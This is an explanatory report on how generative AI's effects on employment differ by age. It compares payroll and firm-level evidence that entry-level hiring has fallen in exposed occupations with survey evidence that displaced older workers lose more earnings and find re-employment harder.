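# How generative AI displacement falls on workers at different ages and career stages

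## What displacement, exposure and career stage mean here

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code or images from a written request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used such software for much office work, including drafting letters, answering customers, writing programs and checking figures. Economists disagree about which workers stand to lose from this. Some think new entrants bear most of the loss because employers stop opening junior posts. Others think older workers who lose their jobs lose the most because comparable jobs are hard to find late in a career. A third group of researchers sees no effect of AI on employment by age so far.

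In this report, entry-level means ages of about 22–25, mid-career 35–54 and late-career 55 or over, though the cutoffs vary slightly between studies.

### Layoffs and vacancies that never open

Displacement is the loss of work because a technology does the tasks. It can happen through a layoff, or through a vacancy that an employer never opens. Official surveys define a displaced worker as someone who held a job and lost it involuntarily, which leaves out a 22-year-old whom nobody hired. Unemployment figures include only some of these people. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noted in a 2026 study of the labour market that many young entrants have no previous occupation on record in the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey, and that some leave the labour force instead of looking for work.

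A hiring freeze also has a peculiar effect on the age make-up of a workforce. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start from an accounting identity that holds for any age group:

employment next period = employment now + hires − separations + net ageing

Separations are people leaving the employer for any reason. Net ageing is mainly the number of workers who age into the group minus the number who age out of it.

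A hypothetical firm recruits ten people aged 22 every year, dismisses nobody, and loses staff only when they retire at 62. It has ten workers at each age from 22 to 61, or 400 in all, when it stops hiring.

| Years since the freeze | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–34 | Ages 35–54 | Ages 55–61 | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 90 | 200 | 70 | 400 |
| 1 | 30 | 90 | 200 | 70 | 390 |
| 2 | 20 | 90 | 200 | 70 | 380 |
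| 4 | 0 | 90 | 200 | 70 | 360 |
| 8 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 70 | 320 |

After two years the youngest group has halved, while the whole payroll is down 5%. If the firm had instead laid off 5% of its staff at every age, the youngest group would have lost two of its 40 people. If the firm only reduces recruitment from ten people a year to eight, then after four years it has a fifth fewer workers aged 22–25 but only 2% fewer workers overall. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a similar shortfall of 19% among young Americans in exposed occupations, relative to peers in less exposed ones. As the last row of the table shows, the gap eventually moves up into the next age group.

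Firms hire at all ages and people quit, so a fall in young employment does not by itself show what employers did. Meng and Chen distinguish between freezing hiring, laying workers off, and not replacing workers who leave, which gradually shrinks a cohort. A hiring freeze protects current employees at the expense of job seekers. Layoffs hurt people who have already started their careers, but they may also be young, because firms that dismiss by seniority let their newest recruits go first.

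### How researchers measure exposure

Exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much people already use AI to do it. High exposure does not by itself mean job loss. Most studies score occupations by exposure, divide them into five ranked groups called quintiles, and compare employment in the top and bottom groups. Their results therefore depend heavily on how exposure is scored.

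The most widely used exposure measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would cut the time for a task by at least half at the same quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would save that much time, 0.5 if extra software built on the model would be needed, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, called β in the literature, is the average over its tasks, with core tasks given double weight. For example, an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two score 1, four score 0.5 and the rest score 0, has a β of (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.4. The average occupation scored 0.30 on the human ratings.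 By the same measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had more than half.

When AI halves the time a task takes, a person still has to do the rest, and Eloundou and colleagues state that their score does not distinguish help from replacement. They also acknowledge that the raters knew language models well but many of the occupations poorly, that the 50% threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", and that a job may be more than the sum of its listed tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, object that the ratings describe particular systems at one moment in 2023, but that policy analysts still cite them as if they described AI in general.

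Another approach measures what people do with AI. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, launched the Anthropic Economic Index by matching a million Claude conversations to the O\*NET tasks they most resembled. At least a quarter of the tasks appeared in the conversations for about 36% of occupations, and at least three quarters appeared for about 4%. By Anthropic's March 2026 report, the share of jobs for which at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared had risen to 49%.

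The index also sorts conversations by how the person works with the model. In automating use, Claude does the task, and the user either hands it over outright or passes back error messages until the result works. In complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the user refines a draft together with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check finished work. Handa and colleagues classed 43% of conversations as automating and 57% as complementary. Anthropic (2025) found that outright delegation then rose from 27% to 39% of chats in eight months, but by Anthropic's next count, in November 2025, complementary use was ahead again. In Anthropic's September 2025 figures, automating patterns made up 77% of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software, against about 50% of use in chat.

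Conversation logs also don't show whether a user rewrote or discarded the output, or whether a person asking about nutrition is a dietitian or someone asking for personal reasons. The larger problem is that Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. They ran the same employment regression several times, changing only the source of the conversations. Replacing Claude's consumer chats with its business traffic reversed the sign of the estimated effect on employment. Reweighting the data to match the workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to 93%. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better at measuring how AI helps its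 current users than how it replaces workers. This makes sense, since a worker who has already lost a task to AI no longer asks Claude about it.

Measures of theoretical exposure and actual use can differ widely. Anthropic combined the two in its labour-market study, counting a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and the task appeared often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score was 94%, while actual coverage was 33%.

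Both measures score occupations without using workers' ages, so accountants aged 23 and 58 get the same score, even if the younger one spends the day reconciling accounts and the older one spends it with clients. Using an index of this kind, Sanzenbacher (2026) finds in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* that people near retirement hold jobs just as exposed as those of people in mid-career. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30% whose tasks barely appear in its data, such as cooks and bartenders. The exposed group was older and better educated, and earned 47% more.

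So if job losses simply followed occupational exposure, there would be no particular reason for the youngest workers to lose out first. An age pattern has to come from the hiring channel, as in the imaginary firm, or from differences between junior and senior work within one occupation. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In Anthropic's June 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. These are opinions from a sample heavy in programmers and managers, but they concern the difference between junior and senior work, which occupational scores average away.

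### Why AI could lift novices or replace them

In 2023 the best evidence suggested that beginners would gain most from generative AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so agents who had the tool could be compared with those still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while experienced, highly skilled agents hardly improved at all. The paper suggested that the model had spread the best agents' habits to the rest, so that newcomers learned faster. In the journal version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the average gain is 15%, and the most experienced agents became slightly faster while the quality of their work fell a little.

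Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar result for writing, also in 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks like those in their jobs, and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. That half took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18% higher. The gap between weak and strong writers narrowed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found benefits, with shorter chats and higher customer ratings, but there were signs that the AI tool can disrupt the routines of the best agents.

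These results could be a reason to hire fewer junior staff, although many readers took them to mean that AI would make junior staff worth more. If each novice resolves 34% more issues an hour, a fixed number of issues takes about 25% fewer novice hours (1 / 1.34 ≈ 0.75). Novice employment then falls unless demand for support grows by about a third. The 2023 study also found that agents with the tool were more likely to stay in their jobs, which is good for them but leaves fewer posts to refill. Both early experiments gave AI to people who already had the work to do, so neither tested whether an employer with the same tool would still recruit beginners.

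AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal on their own, make that omission more serious. The tools of 2023 mostly needed someone at the keyboard, but in late 2026 agents can work for hours without supervision, writing and debugging software, researching sales leads or monitoring markets. A senior employee can give an agent a whole assignment that would once have gone to a junior colleague.

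Whether AI replaces junior workers or helps them depends partly on the knowledge their work requires. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge, such as how to sense that a client is about to leave or which shortcut will cause trouble in six months, comes only with practice. Recent graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, the core of formal education, and complements the tacit knowledge of senior staff.

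This account of why the young might lose first is plausible, but the boundary between the two kinds of knowledge can shift. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) describe how programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. These systems left out anything the specialists could not put into words. Later systems learn from examples, and a model that learns from the best agents' conversations may pick up things those agents never stated as rules. If that is what improved the novices' performance in the customer-support study, tacit knowledge gives the workers who have it less protection in jobs that leave a written record.

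In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson examine whether the tasks a technology removes from a job require more or less skill than those that remain. Suppose software takes over an accounts clerk's data entry and leaves the judgement calls about odd transactions. The job now requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises while employment falls. Suppose instead that the software handles the odd transactions and leaves the data entry. More people can now do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of US data. When the easy tasks are automated, a new entrant finds the job better paid but harder to get. When the hard tasks are automated, the job is easier to enter, but pay falls for experienced clerks, who had earned more because few others could do those tasks.

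## The case that new entrants bear most of the loss

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford University, cite the warning among the concerns behind *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, but their claim about what has happened so far is narrower. They see employment of people in their early twenties falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hire fewer of them. They see no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* by comparing firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not.

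Both teams suspect that AI is taking over the routine work that firms used to give beginners, and that employers are therefore leaving junior posts unfilled while keeping their experienced staff. Erik Brynjolfsson sees this as part of a long pattern in which technology destroys some jobs and creates others. "There is a transition over time, and that's what we are seeing now," he told CBS News.

### Employment at ages 22–25

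ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, serves firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the records of firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time. They kept full-time workers under 70 and matched each job title to an occupation and its β score. When a job title was missing, as it was for roughly 30% of the sample, they filled it in from the worker's records in other months if they could.

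With records on this scale, researchers can follow one age group in one set of occupations month by month, for which household surveys are too small to be reliable. But the sample leans towards large firms, manufacturing, wholesale trade and AI-exposed occupations, and has too few shops, hotels and restaurants. Because every firm has to be present throughout, it also leaves out companies founded after January 2021. Results were similar when firms could enter and leave the sample, but ADP has few very small clients, so the data could still miss start-ups that hire beginners whom larger companies turn away.

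Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile of occupations. At ages 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 / 110 ≈ 0.81).

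| Occupations, ages 22–25 | Share of the age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| Three less exposed quintiles | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All occupations | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

Nearly half of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which is not independent of the decline in the more exposed ones. A graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and becomes a home health aide lowers employment in the more exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones. So the 19% is not the share of young people who lost work to AI. The age group as a whole had about 2% fewer jobs than in November 2022, while employment grew in every older group. Payroll records also don't show whether the people these firms didn't hire found work elsewhere, went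 back to college or stopped looking.

An 11% fall over three and a half years is far smaller than the 50% in Amodei's forecast, although the forecast has up to three and a half years left. The shortfall was 15% by the same measure in the data for July 2025, and it is growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results every month, reported in October 2026 that the declines in exposed occupations were still deepening for early-career workers.

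The lab finds large declines in employment among software developers and customer service representatives aged 22–25. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, age makes little difference, and among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that early-career employment is rising in about 30% of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed.

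In the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI, employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year for women aged 22–25 since November 2022 and by 2.5% a year for men of the same age, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Women are also more likely to work in those occupations. In the past year, though, young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed quintile, where AI is unlikely to be the cause. As a result, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations widened by only 1.8 points for young women that year, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since 2022. The least exposed occupations account for only 6.4% of the jobs in the sample, so their yearly figures may be erratic.

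Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the labour force. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but states that take up AI early may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

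### Where people hand tasks over to AI

If AI is replacing beginners, their employment should fall most in occupations where people hand over whole tasks to it. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered three measures of each occupation's use of Claude into one regression: automating use, complementary use and total use. At ages 22–25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher in automating use. Complementary use and total use made no statistically significant difference at that age. The effect of automating use was smaller in older age groups, and they consider this pattern their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting employment.

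The measure comes from conversation logs, so Yin and Ogut's warning that results can change with the source of the conversations applies. But with later data that combine consumer and business use, the estimate for the youngest workers was still about 8 points. Both sets of logs date from after much of the fall in employment, so they cannot establish that automating use came first. The evidence that complementary use protects young workers is even weaker. In the first set of data, young people's employment grew fast in the occupations with the highest complementary share, but growth did not rise steadily with that share, and the pattern in the later data is mixed.

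### Hiring, departures and pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from it. They add up each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so dismissals cannot explain the employment gap. Instead, a gap in hiring opened between more and less exposed young workers after 2022.

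A general hiring slump could produce some of this age pattern without any change in how employers view beginners. Suppose a firm's yearly hires equal 40% of its young staff but only 10% of its older staff, since most people enter an occupation early in life. If the firm cuts all hiring by a quarter, the young group loses 10 percentage points of growth and the older group loses 2.5. In an analysis of hires and separations, Meng and Chen find that hiring accounts for part of young workers' relative decline in exposed jobs, but not because their hiring rate fell by a larger proportion than that of older workers.

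Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start at 22 or later, which makes employment at that age especially sensitive to hiring. But they also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18–21, where exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new hires. They calculate that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers below the rate needed to replace those who leave or grow older.

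The study finds little difference in base pay by age or exposure, although one might expect weaker demand for beginners to lower their pay too. Averages can mislead because a firm that stops hiring is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, so the authors also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new recruits. Stayers' real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure.

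Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions, equity and tips, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is highest. A software company could therefore have cut its graduates' share awards without the cut appearing in these figures. Employers are also slow to change salaries. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI may also be removing easy tasks in some jobs and hard ones in others, with opposite effects on pay. However, according to IESE (2025), a business school in Spain, Mireia Giné, José Azar and Javier Sanz-Espín find in a working paper that US wages and job mobility decline in the fields most exposed to generative AI, especially for junior employees. They use official wage statistics and data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online résumés and job advertisements.

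### Why the headline figure changed

Earlier versions of the Stanford study put the relative decline for young workers at 13% with data to July 2025, and at 16% with data to September 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with the latest one, 19%. They came from regressions that compared groups of workers inside the same firm, so that a company cutting staff across the board would not count as evidence about AI. The 19% is a plain comparison of headcounts without that adjustment, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer because it requires no modelling choices. On the headcount measure, the decline grew from 15% to 19% over the year.

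The regressions had also become less stable. The current version matches ADP's job titles to occupations better and now fills in missing titles. Applying the August 2025 method to the current data gives an estimated fall of 5.3 log points (about 5%) in the most exposed quintile, down from 11.7 in the original release and no longer statistically significant. In the second most exposed quintile, the estimated fall is 12.8 log points, up from 10.5. With looser rules about which firms to include, the falls in the two quintiles are 6.8 and 11.3 log points respectively, and both are significant.

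There is still evidence that young people have lost ground within firms, but it is weaker than the 19% suggests. The drop is also larger in the second most exposed quintile than in the most exposed one, which is odd. Some of the 19% may reflect how the particular firms that employ young people in exposed jobs have fared.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen present their six main findings as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revised study, they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. The gap survives several controls but shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. Government records show a similar pattern to the payroll data. In *You’re (not)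 Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, Tucker finds that employment at ages 22–24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because hiring fell.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger identified firms that were advertising for people to install AI, because an occupation's exposure score does not measure whether a given employer uses it. The May 2026 version of their study combines LinkedIn résumés with job advertisements, both from Revelio Labs, for about 281,000 US firms and 65 million workers between 2015 and early 2025.

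The researchers searched almost 200 million job advertisements for terms such as "LLM" and "prompt engineering", and found 603,152 that contained at least one. They then used a language model to classify these, and it identified 131,845 as seeking a "GenAI integrator", their term for someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement. The 10,433 adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but accounted for 16% of employment. As a check, the researchers looked at how workers described their own jobs on LinkedIn. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI rose much faster at adopters than at other firms.

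"Junior" in this study refers to rank, meaning the bottom two of seven levels that Revelio assigns to jobs using the title and the worker's history and age. The group could include a 40-year-old who has just changed career, and it excludes some 25-year-olds.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed parallel paths. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm, also gives a relative fall of about 9%. The fall was sharpest in highly exposed occupations, and it was larger for juniors from mid-ranking universities than for those from the most or least prestigious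 ones.

Here too, the decline came from reduced hiring. After the start of 2023, adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter relative to non-adopters, while junior departures fell by about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80%, relative to an average of 5.06 junior hires per firm. But that average appears to cover all firms, and adopters are much larger. They averaged about 30 hires each per quarter over the whole period, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer is a reduction of about 27%.

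Even that may overstate the effect of adoption, because the regression measures changes in the number of hires instead of percentage changes. Suppose every firm had cut junior hiring by a fifth for reasons unrelated to AI. A typical adopter would then have hired three fewer juniors a quarter and a typical non-adopter about one fewer, and the difference of two would show up in the regression as an effect of adoption. The 9% fall in junior employment does not have this problem because it is based on proportional changes.

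The greater weakness is that adopters differ from other firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at non-adopters. A quarter are in the information sector, compared with 6% of non-adopters, and 47% of their juniors work in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22%. Any other shock to large, technology-minded employers after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for separate trends by industry and seniority, and find that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to earlier interest-rate surprises. They acknowledge that unobserved differences may remain.

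The timing is also puzzling. Before 2023 only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advertisement, so roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters could have done so by the time junior employment began to fall. The paper suggests that ChatGPT changed what firms expected. If a company thinks software will soon do a junior job, leaving the post unfilled is cheaper than dismissing someone later. Some of the decline could then prove temporary, if firms overestimated how soon AI could do the work.

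When firms are lined up by the date of their first integrator advertisement, junior employment shows no unusual movement in the eight quarters before the advertisement, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This timing ties the decline more closely to adoption, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms cut hiring in anticipation. If they had, firms that first advertised in 2024 should already have been losing juniors in 2023. The two results are consistent only if the earliest adopters account for most of the early fall, or if the advertisements are a poor guide to when firms began to use or plan for AI.

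Both comparisons are relative, so neither measures the total change in junior employment across the economy. Juniors that adopters turned away may have found jobs at other firms, which would widen the gap without reducing the overall number of junior jobs.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, has made a similar comparison for Britain, which he described to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He scores each firm by the average exposure of its employees' occupations, then compares more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, hiring, headcount and salaries followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, the more exposed firms gradually hired fewer people, paid lower salaries and, in particular, employed fewer juniors.

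Nearly all of this occurred in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage industries, exposed and less exposed firms continued to behave alike. This pattern would be consistent with AI doing the kind of work that well-paid offices give to trainees, but a downturn in professional services would produce the same pattern. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the results could reflect uncertainty, with firms delaying recruitment because they do not know whether they will need the people in a few years. If so, young people can lose jobs to AI before AI is able to do them, as Hosseini and Lichtinger's account of expectations also implies.

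British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that the junior share of new hires in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia is 8–11 percentage points lower than in 2019. Entry-level hires are down 14–29% and senior hires are up 5–21%. The similarity across four countries suggests a common cause, but the period since 2019 also includes the pandemic and the spread of remote work, which the article discusses as a rival explanation. In Sweden, researchers have found a 5.5% relative fall in employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations within the same employers.

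The official assessment for France is more tentative. In June 2026 DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, wrote that young people's entry into work seems to be slowing and that this could be linked to AI. It added that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because adoption by firms is still limited and too little time has passed.

### Why beginners might be the easiest to replace

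In the early experiments AI helped beginners most, which seems to contradict the idea that it makes employers want fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the two with a simple model. Tasks run from simple to complex, and juniors do those below a certain threshold while seniors do the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks completely. It also makes people faster at the tasks that remain, juniors more so than seniors. The firm's demand for junior labour then changes as follows:

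change in junior labour = − displacement + productivity effect + reallocation

Displacement is the work juniors used to do on tasks that AI now performs. Reallocation is the work they take over from seniors because AI has narrowed the difference in skill. The productivity effect, which can be positive or negative, is the change in labour on the tasks juniors keep. For each of those tasks,

labour after / labour before = ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

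Here δ is the juniors' gain in speed, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task's output for another's. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects the fall in the firm's costs.

If the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and ρ is 1, and the novices' 34% gain in the customer-support experiment again means about 25% less junior labour per task. If σ is 0.5, the reduction is at least 14%. If σ is well above 1, the firm may want more junior labour, because it shifts towards the tasks that have become cheaper. The model holds the firm's total output constant, so it leaves out the possibility that lower costs bring in more customers and create more jobs. Experiments that give AI to existing employees measure only δ in these formulas.

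Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for displacement and reallocation in the text of 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms, which they matched to O\*NET tasks. At adopting firms, exposed tasks became less common in junior advertisements after ChatGPT's release. Growth was 15–17 percentage points lower for the most exposed tasks than for the least exposed, although the estimate is only marginally significant. Senior advertisements showed no such change. They found no sign of offsetting reallocation, since tasks that had belonged to seniors did not move into junior advertisements. They also report that people delegate outright in more than half of Claude conversations about work typical of junior occupations, compared with 40% of those about work typical of senior occupations.

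Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested their explanation that AI replaces codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. They had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much the work relies on each kind of knowledge, averaged the ratings by occupation, and compared occupations above and below the mean. Among workers aged 22–25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while among older workers it grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

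Both patterns fit the theory, but the link between codified knowledge and slower growth in young people's employment is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The tacit-knowledge result for experienced workers remains under the same control. The evidence therefore supports the theory better as an explanation of why experienced workers do well than of why beginners do badly.

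The test may not be precise enough to settle the matter. The language model's instructions defined codified knowledge as the kind people learn through formal education, so a high score mostly indicates a graduate job. If AI replaces what colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured. If recent graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the control is appropriate. One clue is that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment has also fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed, a pattern that a problem affecting only graduates would not produce.

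## The case that displaced older workers lose most

Employment figures count every lost job equally. An unfilled junior post and the layoff of a 54-year-old each lower employment by one, even if the junior applicant finds another first job within months and the 54-year-old never earns as much again. Economists who expect older workers to lose most therefore look at how much income each person loses. They can accept that AI has so far mainly reduced junior hiring, because they think starting a career late costs a worker much less than losing one built over decades.

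### Layoffs from exposed jobs

Every two years, the US government uses the Displaced Worker Supplement to the Current Population Survey to ask people who lost a job involuntarily in the previous three calendar years what happened to them next. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, analyzed the answers of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

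People who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after the loss. Getting back to full-time work took about five weeks longer than for other displaced workers among those aged 35 and over, and about three weeks longer among those under 35. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work, and fewer of them took a second job alongside it. Mei suggests that young people may find it easier to adjust to AI.

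The two-week difference between the age groups is small and must rest on few people. The sample averages about 1,500 people a year who had lost jobs, and only some of them had worked in exposed occupations. The government also ran the latest survey in January 2026, when someone who had lost a job the previous October had been looking for three months, so the one-year figure for this group must rest largely on unfinished searches. Lichtenberg does not say whether Mei compared older workers with others of their own age. If not, part of the five weeks is the ordinary delay that older job seekers face with or without AI.

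Workers in exposed occupations can also lose their jobs for reasons other than AI. The survey would count a programmer whose employer closed a failing product, and a general slump in technology hiring would also lengthen that programmer's job search. Like all official figures on displaced workers, the survey leaves out graduates who have yet to find a first job.

Mei considers the new effects similar in size to those of earlier technologies, which Goldman had studied over a much longer period. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that Mei and Jessica Rindels used surveys that follow more than 20,000 Americans for decades, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980, then traced the careers of people who lost jobs in them.

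In the ten years after workers lost jobs to technology, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many moved into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their jobs also made their skills less valuable elsewhere. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. Even so, those who lost jobs between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth than people never displaced, largely because they bought homes later, and they were less likely to be married at any given age.

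The younger workers in that study recovered by moving up into new, more analytical occupations, which the new technology complemented. Generative AI can do much analytical work, so fewer young workers may be able to recover this way now. The study also covers late careers for just one generation, since the people born in the 1980s have only reached their late thirties or forties.

### Re-employment and pay by age

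The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million people who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey. Its detailed figures cover the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25–54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55–64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over. Some of those not working had retired, at least some of them by choice.

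This gap is much older than generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Reemployment of displaced workers by age, January 2004* (2004) gives reemployment rates of 56% at ages 55–64 and 24% at 65 and over for people who lost long-held jobs in 2001–03. The 2026 rates had also changed little from the survey two years earlier.

Re-employment rates for office workers do not stand out either. About 65% of displaced managers and professionals had found work, the same as for service workers, and the rate for sales and office staff was 69%. If AI had made office workers much harder to re-employ, their rates would probably be lower. But these categories are broad, and many of the job losses date from 2023 and 2024, so a recent effect might not show up in the figures. The share of people displaced from professional and related occupations who were still unemployed did rise, to 20.4%.

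Among people of all ages who lost a full-time job and found another, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a study of how quickly an economy can absorb workers displaced by AI, uses the January 2024 survey for a breakdown by age.

| Age | Share of displaced workers | Weekly pay in the lost job | Pay kept in the new job | Left the labour force |
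|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 38% | $1,062 | 95% | 4% |
| 35–54 | 41% | $1,771 | 92% | 6% |
| 55–67 | 21% | $1,878 | 74% | 18% |

After adjusting for inflation, the youngest group earned about 5% less in the new job, and the oldest 26% less. Some of the difference may reflect shorter hours, since weekly pay also falls when someone near retirement chooses part-time work. The last column counts only people who had drawn unemployment benefit or done some paid work since losing their job, and excludes those still looking for work.

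### Why losses grow with age and tenure

Someone who has handled claims at one insurer for 22 years knows its software, its unwritten exceptions and which colleague can unblock a payment. Another insurer will pay for their general knowledge of claims, but not for what they know about their old employer. Economists call this second kind of knowledge firm-specific human capital, and long-serving employees have the most of it.

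Athey and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, give two further reasons why tenure matters. Some firms pay more than others for the same work, and people gradually move to the firms that pay better. After a layoff, they have to start that search again. Employers may also pay new recruits less than they are worth and veterans more, as a reward for staying. A veteran who loses such a job at 55 has already worked for the lower pay and loses the higher pay that was meant to make up for it.

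Age can also put off the next employer. If recruiting and training someone costs $20,000, that is $1,000 a year over 20 years of service but $4,000 a year over five. A firm can therefore pass over a 60-year-old without prejudice, although many 25-year-olds will also leave within five years. An employer who assumes that older applicants are slow to learn new software adds bias to this calculation, and rejected applicants usually can't tell whether they were turned down mainly because of cost or bias.

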